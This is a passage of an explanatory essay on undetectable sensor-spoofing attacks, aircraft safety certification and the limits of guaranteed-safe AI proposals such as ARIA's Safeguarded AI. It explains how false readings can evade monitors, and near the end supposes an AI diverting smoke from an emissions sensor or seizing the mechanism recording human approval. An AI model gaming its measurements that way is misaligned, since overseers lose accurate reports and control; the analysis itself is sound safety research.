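### False signals that leave no residual

Monitors look for readings that do not fit a model, so a careful attacker sends readings that do. Fabio Pasqualetti, Florian Dörfler and a colleague worked out exactly when this is possible. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* defines an attack u as undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, such that

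y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

If the system produces the same sensor readings when it starts in x₁ under attack as when it starts in x₂ without an attack, no monitor can tell the two cases apart. Any monitor must therefore either miss the attack or raise an alarm during normal operation.

Their model is linear, so the effects of the starting state and the attack simply add up. Subtracting one side from the other gives

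y(x₁ − x₂, u, t) = 0

An attack is undetectable when some starting state would exactly cancel its effect on every sensor. Control theorists use the term "zero dynamics" for motion that never appears in the output. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems -- Part I* (2012) states that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the zero dynamics.

Suppose an attacker makes the braking car's rangefinder read 15 m too long from the moment the monitor starts. The readings are exactly those of a car that began 15 m further back. They fall at the correct rate, even during braking, so the residual is zero throughout. The car starts braking when the reading reaches 42 m, but the true distance is then 27 m, so it hits the obstacle at 11.4 m/s, or about 41 km/h.

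The table assumes noise-free sensors and a car that has not yet begun to brake.

| Sensors on the car | Sensors the attacker controls | Distance errors that leave no residual |
|---|---|---|
| One rangefinder | The rangefinder | Constant or steadily growing |
| Rangefinder and speedometer | The rangefinder | Constant only |
| Rangefinder and speedometer | Both | Constant or steadily growing |
| Two rangefinders | One of them | None |

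With only a rangefinder, the software cannot distinguish a steadily growing error in the distance readings from a slower car. Adding a speedometer that has not been spoofed reveals that error, but not a constant one. With two rangefinders, the software can detect any attack on one of them, but it cannot determine which one is giving false readings. The papers call such an attack detectable but not identifiable.

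The exact result requires the 15 m error to be present from the start of the drive, which may be difficult for the attacker to arrange. If the error starts halfway through, the reading jumps and the monitor detects it. But if the monitor tolerates a speed error of 0.5 m/s, as in the earlier example, the attacker can add the 15 m gradually over 30 seconds.

*Part I* also shows that checks on readings from a single moment are weaker still. They cannot detect any attack that acts on the system's dynamics, and an attacker can easily design false measurements that pass them. The paper constructs undetectable attacks on standard models of power and water networks, including one that destabilises a small power grid and another that steals water from a reservoir. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems -- Part II* (Pasqualetti and Dörfler, 2012) presents monitors that track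 how readings change over time and cover attacks on both the physical process and its sensors.

Such attacks are difficult because the attacker has to know the system's model well and control enough of its sensors. In satellite navigation, however, a single transmitter can imitate all the satellites at once. If it imitates them consistently, the receiver's own residual test does not detect the spoofing.

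### What each defence assumes

Defences against spoofing replace the assumption that a sensor is truthful with a different one, usually about what an attacker cannot do.

| Defence | What it prevents | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Messages from an impostor | Keys stay secret, and the real sender's data are correct |
| Dissimilar sensors | An attack through one physical channel | The attacker cannot falsify the others consistently |
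| Checks on the signal's direction and frequency | A transmitter in the wrong place or moving at the wrong speed | The attacker cannot reproduce the right geometry |
| Shielding | Sound or magnetic fields that reach the sensor from outside | The shield blocks the attack but not the quantity to be measured |
| Secure state estimation | False readings from a few sensors | The attacker controls no more than the stated number |

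Authentication adds a cryptographic code that only the genuine sender can produce. It would stop an impostor from faking ADS-B traffic, but an aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver would still broadcast a false position with a valid code. It also cannot protect a gyroscope or a wheel sensor, because the motion and magnetic fields they measure carry no such code.

The TCAS specification requires a unit to accept any correctly addressed message. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues warn that even after an upgrade that adds authentication, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft that lacks it. Ignoring older aircraft would stop this attack, but it would also remove protection against collisions with them.

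Each airline could add some checks without waiting for others. A receiver could measure the vertical angle from which a transponder reply arrives and compare it with the altitude the reply reports. An attacker would then need an antenna above an airliner to make it descend, which would rule out almost every attack from the ground. The receiver could also compare the signal's frequency shift with the speed at which the intruder seems to approach. Neither check would stop a well-equipped attacker in the air, but both would make an attack much harder.

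Dissimilar sensors are probably the best general defence. The drone that survived the sound attack had a magnetometer on the affected axis, and sound does not disturb a magnetometer in the same way. For spoofed airliners, IATA recommends that crews compare their position with ground radio beacons, inertial navigation and air traffic control. This works only if the crew becomes suspicious in time and the beacons are still in service. The inertial system also needs to be independent of GPS, because if it is regularly corrected with a false GPS position, it will eventually show the same false position.

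Shielding suits sensors that do not need to receive the type of signal used in the attack. A gyroscope measures rotation, so an engineer can surround it with foam to keep out sound, but a GPS antenna has to let in radio signals. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) notes that shielding, new circuits and changes to a sensor's sampling rate all require hardware modifications, so they do not directly help drones already in use.

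Finding the transmitter is a slower remedy, but it can end an attack. Longo, Ratto and colleagues propose locating it from the messages that airliners already broadcast during an alert. Their program keeps many possible locations and gives more weight to those that fit each new message. In simulations, its median error was 855 m. For the Washington alerts, data from two aircraft narrowed the source's location to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter. If that is wrong, the estimate should spread out over the map instead of settling on a false location, so investigators would at least know that the assumption had failed.

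## How aircraft certification divides assurance between software and sensors

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer has to show a regulator such as the FAA that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Engineers check the software for mistakes, and check harder where a mistake could do more damage. For sensors, they estimate how often each one will fail. These estimates leave out spoofing, because the FAA's definition of an outside event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

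### From a hazard to a probability target

Suppose a new airliner has a function that lowers the nose automatically when the measured angle of attack is too high. Before deciding how to build it, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. Suppose they rate the loss of the function as major and an unwanted activation as hazardous. (By most accounts, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as only major.)

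Each rating has a target. The table lists the targets from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, and the level of software checking that usually goes with each.

| Severity | Highest probability per flight hour | Expected occurrence | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ | Several times across a number of aircraft | C |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | B |
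| Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | A |

A catastrophic outcome must also never follow from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

The numbers date from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The FAA has kept these values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, but it does not treat them as goals for the accident rate.

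Engineers next divide the target among the parts of the system. An unwanted activation could come from a vane that reads too high, an air-data unit that corrupts the value, an electrical fault in the flight-control computer, or a mistake in the software. Two industry guidelines cover this work, ARP4754B for developing an aircraft and its systems and ARP4761A for the safety analyses.

### Why software has a level and a sensor has a rate

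The FAA defines a failure as an event that stops a component from working as intended, and an error as a mistake by a person. An error in a requirement, a design or a repair can cause a failure, but the FAA does not count the error itself as a failure.

A vane can wear out or bend, or its heater can fail. Among many identical vanes, a roughly constant fraction will fail each hour, and an airline can count the failures. About 300,000 vane-hours without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hundred aircraft with two vanes each, flying 10 hours a day, accumulate that many in five months.

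Software does not wear out. Every copy contains the same mistakes from the first flight, and a mistake has an effect only when particular inputs arrive. The software's failure rate therefore depends on how often those inputs occur, which nobody can know for an undiscovered mistake. Testing could in principle bound the rate directly, but demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

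Standards therefore specify how software must be developed and checked instead of setting a maximum failure probability. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. One objective is to trace the code to the requirements it implements, and another concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. At level A they must show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. None of these levels corresponds to a failure probability, so level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours.

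DO-254 applies the same approach to complex electronic hardware, such as programmable chips. A chip needs both treatments because its designers can make mistakes and its circuits can break.

Sensors have to meet equipment standards. In the United States, technical standard orders set minimum performance for items such as pitot probes and air-data computers, and DO-160 describes tests for heat, vibration, water and other conditions. The manufacturer then supplies a failure rate, preferably from service experience. The FAA acknowledges that such data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates and tells manufacturers to make conservative allowances for the imprecision.

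A sensor's failure rate can leave out the kinds of faults involved in both MAX accidents. A repair shop miscalibrated the Lion Air vane, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of maintenance errors. If a bird broke the Ethiopian vane, a rate based only on worn or defective parts would also exclude that outside event.

### Where the assumptions go

Suppose the designers give the new function two vanes and let it act only if both read high. The safety of this design depends on the vanes failing independently. ARP4761A includes three analyses for finding reasons they might not, and earlier accidents and incidents show what each analysis should catch.

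| Analysis | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Problems between items installed close together | Vanes 2 and 3, side by side on an Airbus A340, were wrong at the same time |
| Particular risk analysis | Outside events such as bird strikes and lightning | Ice crystals obstructed several pitot probes on Air France 447 |
| Common mode analysis | Shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance | A maintenance company rinsed the Perpignan A320 without protecting its vanes |

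Under ARP4754B, engineers have to record and justify each assumption as part of validation. If they cannot validate an assumption, the FAA tells them to add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

The software team receives the outcome as a requirement, such as "command nose-down trim only if both vanes exceed the threshold and agree within 5 degrees". Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, a guide to the previous edition, explains that the software team must also report any requirements of its own to the system and safety engineers, who check whether they create a new hazard. One such requirement could be a rule to hold the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds, like the one on Qantas 72.

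After that, the software team checks the program against the requirement. The safety engineers are responsible for assessing whether both vanes might freeze at the same angle.

### What a formal proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal proofs as evidence for certification. A proof can replace some of the reviews and tests that would otherwise show that a design meets its requirements or that code implements its design. According to published accounts, Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

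The supplement requires the notation to have an exact mathematical meaning and the method to be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Reluplex would have difficulty meeting the soundness requirement because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Developers must also justify the assumptions in a proof and still test the program on the flight computer, since a proof about source code does not cover everything that can go wrong when the program runs there.

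A developer could use DO-333 to prove that the new function follows its two-vane rule for every possible pair of readings. If both vanes froze at 20 degrees, for example, the program would command the nose down, as the rule requires. The proof would not show that the rule itself is adequate, which the developer would assess under ARP4754B and ARP4761A.

### A fault tree for two vanes

A fault tree traces a dangerous outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If several independent failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

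This example sets a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for unwanted activations caused by false readings. All the rates are invented. Each vane fails once in 100,000 hours, every flight lasts one hour, and mechanics repair any fault before the next flight. The calculation pessimistically assumes that a failed vane always reads high and that two failed vanes always agree.

| Design | Calculation | Result per hour | Target of 10⁻⁷ |
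|---|---|---|---|
| One vane | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Missed by a factor of 100 |
| Two independent vanes | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | Met |
| Two vanes, 5% of failures common-cause | 0.05 × 10⁻⁵, plus about 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Missed by a factor of 5 |
| The same two vanes and a calculated angle | 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Met |

In the third design, the chance of two separate failures hardly matters, because the common cause is about 5,000 times as likely. The FAA accepts a result up to three times the target for a hazardous failure condition as "on the order of" that target, but 5 × 10⁻⁷ exceeds even that limit. A third vane of the same type would not help if the common cause disables all three.

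The fourth design adds an angle calculated from pitch and flight path, which is wrong once in 10,000 hours. This calculation is ten times less reliable than a vane, but it improves the result by a factor of 10,000 as long as nothing that disables the vanes also affects it.

For two vanes to pass, the common-cause share would have to be at most 3 per cent, or 1 per cent to meet the target exactly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below 1 per cent, an analyst would need about 300 vane failures with no common cause among them. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes 30 million vane-hours, or 15 million flight hours on two-vane aircraft. A new design has no such record, so the figure depends largely on engineering judgement.

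If unwanted activation were catastrophic, no share of common-cause failures, however small, would be acceptable. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two vanes disabled by the same water would count as one failure. A single failure may never cause a catastrophe.

Requiring the vanes to agree also means the function stops working if either one fails, which happens about twice in 100,000 hours. The target for a major failure is once in 100,000 hours, but the FAA allows a factor of two, so the design only just passes.

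Losing the function is usually harmless because pilots rarely need it. The FAA accepts 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour as the rate at which conditions requiring a stall warning occur. If failure of the function and the need for it are independent, they coincide in about 5 of every 100 billion flight hours. But when the Perpignan crew demonstrated the protection, the chance of needing it was close to 1.

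The same figure suggests that acting on a single vane's reading is risky. Even if only half of vane failures produced a falsely high angle, such failures would occur 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That is twice as often as conditions that really require a stall warning, so most activations would be false.

### Arguments for and against the division

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that fault trees and failure rates suit older, simpler machines. She argues that in systems that depend heavily on software, accidents often happen even though every component works as specified, because the requirements are wrong or the components interact badly. The MAX supports her argument, since the MCAS software met its requirements. In a related criticism, an international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX's certification in 2019 found that the documents submitted to the FAA did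 not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

Software that went through this process has rarely caused an accident by departing from its requirements, which defenders of the division can cite in its favor. Among the airliner sensor failures already described, investigators traced only the Malaysia Airlines 124 upset to software that departed from its requirements. These cases were chosen because a sensor had failed, so they don't show how common software errors are. But they suggest that checking code against requirements works much better than finding the right requirements.

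Dividing the work is also practical because it lets each specialist check what they understand. A programmer has no special knowledge of birds or ice, and an expert on vanes may be unable to review flight software. The weakness is in the handover, where someone has to notice that a requirement relies on two vanes never freezing at the same time. Better software proofs would not remove that weakness.

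### What changed after 2019

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, partly in response to the MAX accidents. Among other things, the Act directed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA included this in its 2024 guidance on system safety.

That guidance also addresses two weaknesses in the MAX's safety argument. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to correct a failure, it should verify that the aircraft provides the warning, that pilots will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Verifying the warning might have revealed the missing AOA DISAGREE alert. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and it should not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. The guidance is not legally binding,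 and a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the regulations.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the regulations themselves, effective 26 September 2024. It mainly targets latent failures, which go unnoticed when they happen. Suppose one of the two vanes can fail unnoticed and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of each interval, the chance that it has failed is about 1 in 100, and the chance of both vanes being wrong has risen from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁷ per hour, even without a common cause.

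The rule sets strict limits when a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to design out the combination. The chance that the latent failure is present must then be at most 1 in 1,000, and the other failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A vane with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would need a test at least every 100 hours. If a design just meets both limits, the combined probability is 10⁻⁸, which must fall tenfold to meet the target for catastrophic failures.

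Little of this rule was a response to the MAX. In 2010, an advisory group recommended consistent limits on latent failures, and European regulators adopted them in January 2020. The FAA also cites an older NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The rule mainly affects new designs, so aircraft already in service can keep flying under the earlier requirements.

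MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the revised formula in *System Design and Analysis* for the average probability per flight hour is incoherent and that nobody could follow it as written. If so, the defect is less serious because *System Design and Analysis* also refers manufacturers to ARP4761 for instructions.

A third change, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), requires more companies, including aircraft manufacturers, to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. Such a system could help a manufacturer notice when reports from aircraft in service contradict an assumption made during certification.

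### Standards for machine learning

DO-178C does not fit neural networks well, because a network's weights come from training and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to deal with such problems. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviewed the gaps in existing standards.

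The committee's main standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but it missed that date. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

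The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for networks whose weights are fixed after training, such as those in the ACAS Xu prototype, because the same inputs normally give the same outputs. The harder problem is showing that the outputs are acceptable for untested inputs.

European regulators are also writing rules for AI. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Until the rules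 are ready, EASA can use special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposed one.

EASA's learning assurance approach requires developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine-learning component must work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the domain might include daylight, visibility above 5 km and distances under 6 km. Developers must then show that their training and test data represent that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for defining the domain, because EASA makes the concept central but gives developers little guidance on how to do so.

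EASA's guidance also calls for the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain. This monitoring can detect a camera image taken in fog but, like a range check, it misses plausible false values such as an angle of attack stuck at 4.2 degrees.

Developers could include sensor faults in the domain, for example by training the runway network on images from a dirty or partly blocked camera. The software process would then cover some faults that conventional certification leaves to safety engineers. But training also makes the software depend on the sensor used in training. A new camera with different colours or distortion could make the network less accurate even if the camera met every equipment standard, so developers might have to collect new data and repeat much of their testing.

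## What the sensor problem means for guaranteed-safe AI

Aviation regulators are working out how to approve neural networks for particular jobs on an aircraft. Some AI researchers want mathematical guarantees for a much wider range of AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call these proposals guaranteed safe (GS) AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

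A GS AI system comes with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

The AI can remain a black box. It proposes an action or a design, and a gatekeeper program accepts the proposal only if it comes with a valid proof. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

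### Where the sensors enter

In the formal definition, the AI chooses each action from its past observations and actions. The world model takes a state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation o and the next state s′:

m(s, a) = a set of distributions over (o, s′)

The framework separates observations from states, so it does not require accurate sensors. An engineer can describe a noisy or broken sensor within the model. The trusted-sensor assumption is then that the real sensor behaves in one of the ways the model allows.

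The table applies this to the braking car, which needs 40 m to stop and has one rangefinder.

| Readings the world model allows | Car brakes at a reading of | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The exact distance | 40 m | The car always stops in time |
| Any value within 2 m of the distance | 42 m | The car always stops in time |
| The same, but the reading sticks on at most 1 approach in 10,000 | 42 m | The car stops in time on at least 99.99% of approaches |
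| Any value at all | Any distance | Nothing, unless the car never moves |

Each row covers more real rangefinders than the one above it. The last row makes no assumptions about the sensor, so nothing useful can be proved from it.

A safety proof also depends on its starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one, since short periods are easier to analyse. But each new proof has to start from the current state, which the verifier gets from sensors. If the rangefinder sticks at 60 m, the verifier can correctly prove that another half-second of driving is safe from that distance, and it will keep approving further half-seconds until the car hits the obstacle.

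Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A trained black-box simulator is Level 1, and a model formally verified against the laws of physics is Level 4. One system can mix levels, and they note that an engineer might want to treat sensors, for example, at Level 5.

Taken literally, a Level 5 guarantee would hold whatever the sensors reported. This is possible for some properties of software, such as a rule that one faulty channel cannot move a voter's output outside the range of the other two, but not for the car with one rangefinder. More rangefinders would help, but the proof would then have to assume a limit on how many can fail together, which is again a claim about the physical world.

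### What the framework does about a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and give a simple formula for the effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and one step per second, this falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. If any error in the model could be catastrophic, p would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per second to meet aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody can measure a probability that small directly, so an engineer would have to derive it from something like a fault tree.

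The framework also includes runtime monitoring, so the system can disable the AI if observations suggest that the world model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This design is sensible, but the backup also needs sensors unaffected by the original fault.

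Another proposal is to build sensors that reveal tampering and erase their cryptographic keys when it happens. Such a sensor could stop someone from opening the case and changing the readings, but not from sending it a false signal. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI chips that work only inside a permitted area among the easier early projects, but these chips could have the same weakness. If a chip gets its location from satellite navigation, spoofed signals could make it work outside that area.

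Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI capable of threatening humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weak because a dangerous AI needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

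### The case against guarantees about the physical world

Critics of GS AI generally accept that formal verification is useful for software. Their argument against extending it to AI systems in the physical world has five steps:

1. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a description of a machine and not to the machine itself.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough.
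3. Even a perfect model would need data about the present state of the world that nobody can collect.
4. More capable AI will help with proofs, but it will not supply the models and data in time.
5. Nobody can easily confirm that a particular machine is the one the proof describes.

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI accept that a proof about a physical system depends on its assumptions. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for example, engineers used formal verification to check its software, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. Defenders reply that a conditional proof still rules out a whole class of failures and requires engineers to write down what they assume. The rebuilt Little Bird helicopter supports the claim about ruling out failures, since its verified software kept out professional hackers even though it could not detect a false GPS position.

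Runtime monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor looks for signs that the condition is false. Some critics argue that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. They are mistaken about monitoring, but they have a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a conditional proof can deliver.

The dispute over modelling is harder to settle. One proposal is to prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce a dangerous virus. Critics conclude that nobody will soon be able to calculate what a new virus would do to a person. They note that researchers in 2022 simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

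Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. It may also include much that cannot. For example, DNA screening software could reject any sequence encoding a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The check would not justify a general claim of safety, because a sequence could cause harm in another way, such as by encoding a toxin.

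A narrower guarantee looks much more realistic. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and engineers could prove that the machine's software accepts nothing else. The proof would not need a model of the human body, because the board would have judged each sequence in advance. The critics are probably right about persuasion and political manipulation, where no comparable list of safe outputs seems possible. If a model included every way people might react to a message, almost no message could be proved safe.

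The third step is closest to the sensor problem. In 2024, researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about one-millionth of a human brain. Defenders answer that a proof rarely needs such detail. To show that a tank stays below 50 degrees, an engineer needs limits on a few temperatures and flows, not the position of every molecule.

The critics overstate how much someone has to measure, since the braking car needs only its distance and speed. But the defenders only reduce the number of measurements, and the few that remain still have to be right, because a single stuck reading is enough to crash the car.

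On the fourth step, events since 2024 have favoured the defenders, at least for software and proofs. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis from May 2026, cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. If AI systems become equally good at writing proofs, the cost of verification could fall sharply.

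But better reasoning cannot recover information that the sensors never supplied. No program, however intelligent, can detect from the readings alone that a rangefinder has always read 15 m too long. A capable AI could still help by suggesting a different sensor or an experiment that would reveal the error.

The fifth step concerns whether a proof matches a physical object. The Lion Air crash shows why this matters, because the safety assessment covered a type of sensor, while the individual sensor on the aircraft had a bias of 21 degrees. Defenders propose combining cryptographic identification with hardware that reveals tampering. This would help show that a component is genuine, but not that it is correctly calibrated. Ammann lists as an open problem how outsiders can trust that a proof applies to the system in question.

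Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an explicit assumption gives a regulator something to question, but it does not show that their assumptions are as safe as anyone else's. A road test uses the car's real sensors, including any faults they have, whereas a proof uses an engineer's description of them. The two methods miss different things, which is a good reason to use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes testing.

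### How far the aircraft analogy goes

Aircraft are an attractive model for AI safety because flying is extremely safe and manufacturers must justify their designs to a regulator. But aircraft sensors work under favourable conditions. The table compares an airliner with an AI agent that can send emails, spend money and run programs for its user.

| | Airliner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the software has to know | A few physical quantities, such as airspeed and altitude | Some clear facts, such as money spent, but also what people intend and whether they would be harmed |
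| Independent sources | Duplicate instruments, plus values calculated from other sensors | Several documents or AI models, which may share the same mistake |
| Failure rates | Service records for many identical parts | Short records in conditions that keep changing |
| Fallback | The crew, or simpler flight controls | Often it can stop, but it may be unable to undo what it has done |
| Deliberate deception | Outside the usual probability targets | Expected |

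The largest difference is in the first row. An angle of attack has a true value in degrees, so an engineer can measure a vane's error by comparing it with a better instrument. Dalrymple and colleagues may want to define harm through things nobody can observe, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. No instrument measures that judgement, so it is unclear what an error bound of ε would mean or how anyone could check it.

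Redundancy is also harder to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of different AI models could detect malicious inputs, much as a car can combine lidar, cameras and radar. As with two vanes, the benefit depends on how independently the models fail. If two detectors each miss one attack in 1,000, both will miss one in a million if they fail independently, but about one in 20,000 if 5 per cent of their misses have a common cause. Models trained on similar text could easily share a larger proportion of their misses.

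Past failure rates may not last, because people react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record no longer predicts the car's safety. A vane's failure rate can also change, but not through this kind of learned reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to assume that using powerful AI will create new situations.

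The fallback row is more favourable to AI. An agent booking a trip can pause and ask its user, whereas an airliner has to keep flying, so frequent false alarms are much more tolerable for the agent. This advantage disappears if the AI runs a power grid, where stopping could itself cause harm.

An AI system, unlike an autopilot, might also interfere with its own measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system trained to maximise human approval might instead take control of the mechanism that records approval. Suppose an AI runs a factory under the rule that the emissions sensor's reading must stay below a limit. The AI could satisfy the rule by diverting smoke from the sensor. A verifier would reject this plan only if the specification referred to the true emissions and the world model included the diversion.

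Open-ended AI therefore has few of the conditions that make sensor assumptions manageable on aircraft. The aircraft analogy works much better for narrow uses, such as controlling a water-treatment plant, where the important quantities can be measured in physical units and engineers can install several kinds of instrument.

### Inputs that arrive as numbers

Even among neural networks, ACAS Xu was an easy case. Its property φ3 could specify a range of distances and angles because the network received those quantities as numbers. A camera-based system receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for all the images that show an aircraft 1,600 ft ahead. An engineer can prove that small changes to each pixel leave the output unchanged, but that proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as those caused by rain.

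The ACAS Xu proofs did not cover perception, which was handled by a surveillance and tracking module that turned signals into numbers before the networks ran. A camera network does much of that module's work and also makes the decision, so engineers find it harder to leave perception out of a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose defining safety for the whole system when nobody can define correct behaviour for one part. For example, a car's specification can forbid collisions without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But the world model must still include limits, derived from data, on how often and in what circumstances the camera network misses a pedestrian.

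Their own examples differ greatly in how much they depend on measurement.

| Example | What the proof needs to know about the world |
|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | Almost nothing, since both programs are text |
| Screening orders for DNA | The order is text, but its effect on the body is not |
| Managing a data centre | Which machines are working and what they are running |
| Driving a car | Where other road users are and what they may do |
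| Diagnosing disease | A patient's condition, inferred from notes and scans |
| Stabilising the climate | The state of the atmosphere, oceans and ecosystems |

Near the top of the table, a verifier can inspect the object that the specification describes, but further down it increasingly has to trust instruments and models. Even pure software depends on hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Still, a specification for translated code is much easier to check than one for a stable climate.

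### ARIA's move towards cybersecurity

The main public programme based on these ideas has moved towards the top of that table. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run it since mid-2024, and the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

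In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he would probably have selected no team. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

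ARIA then cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first group of cyber-physical projects continues to its scheduled end. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to build the model. Dalrymple now advises the programme, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director.

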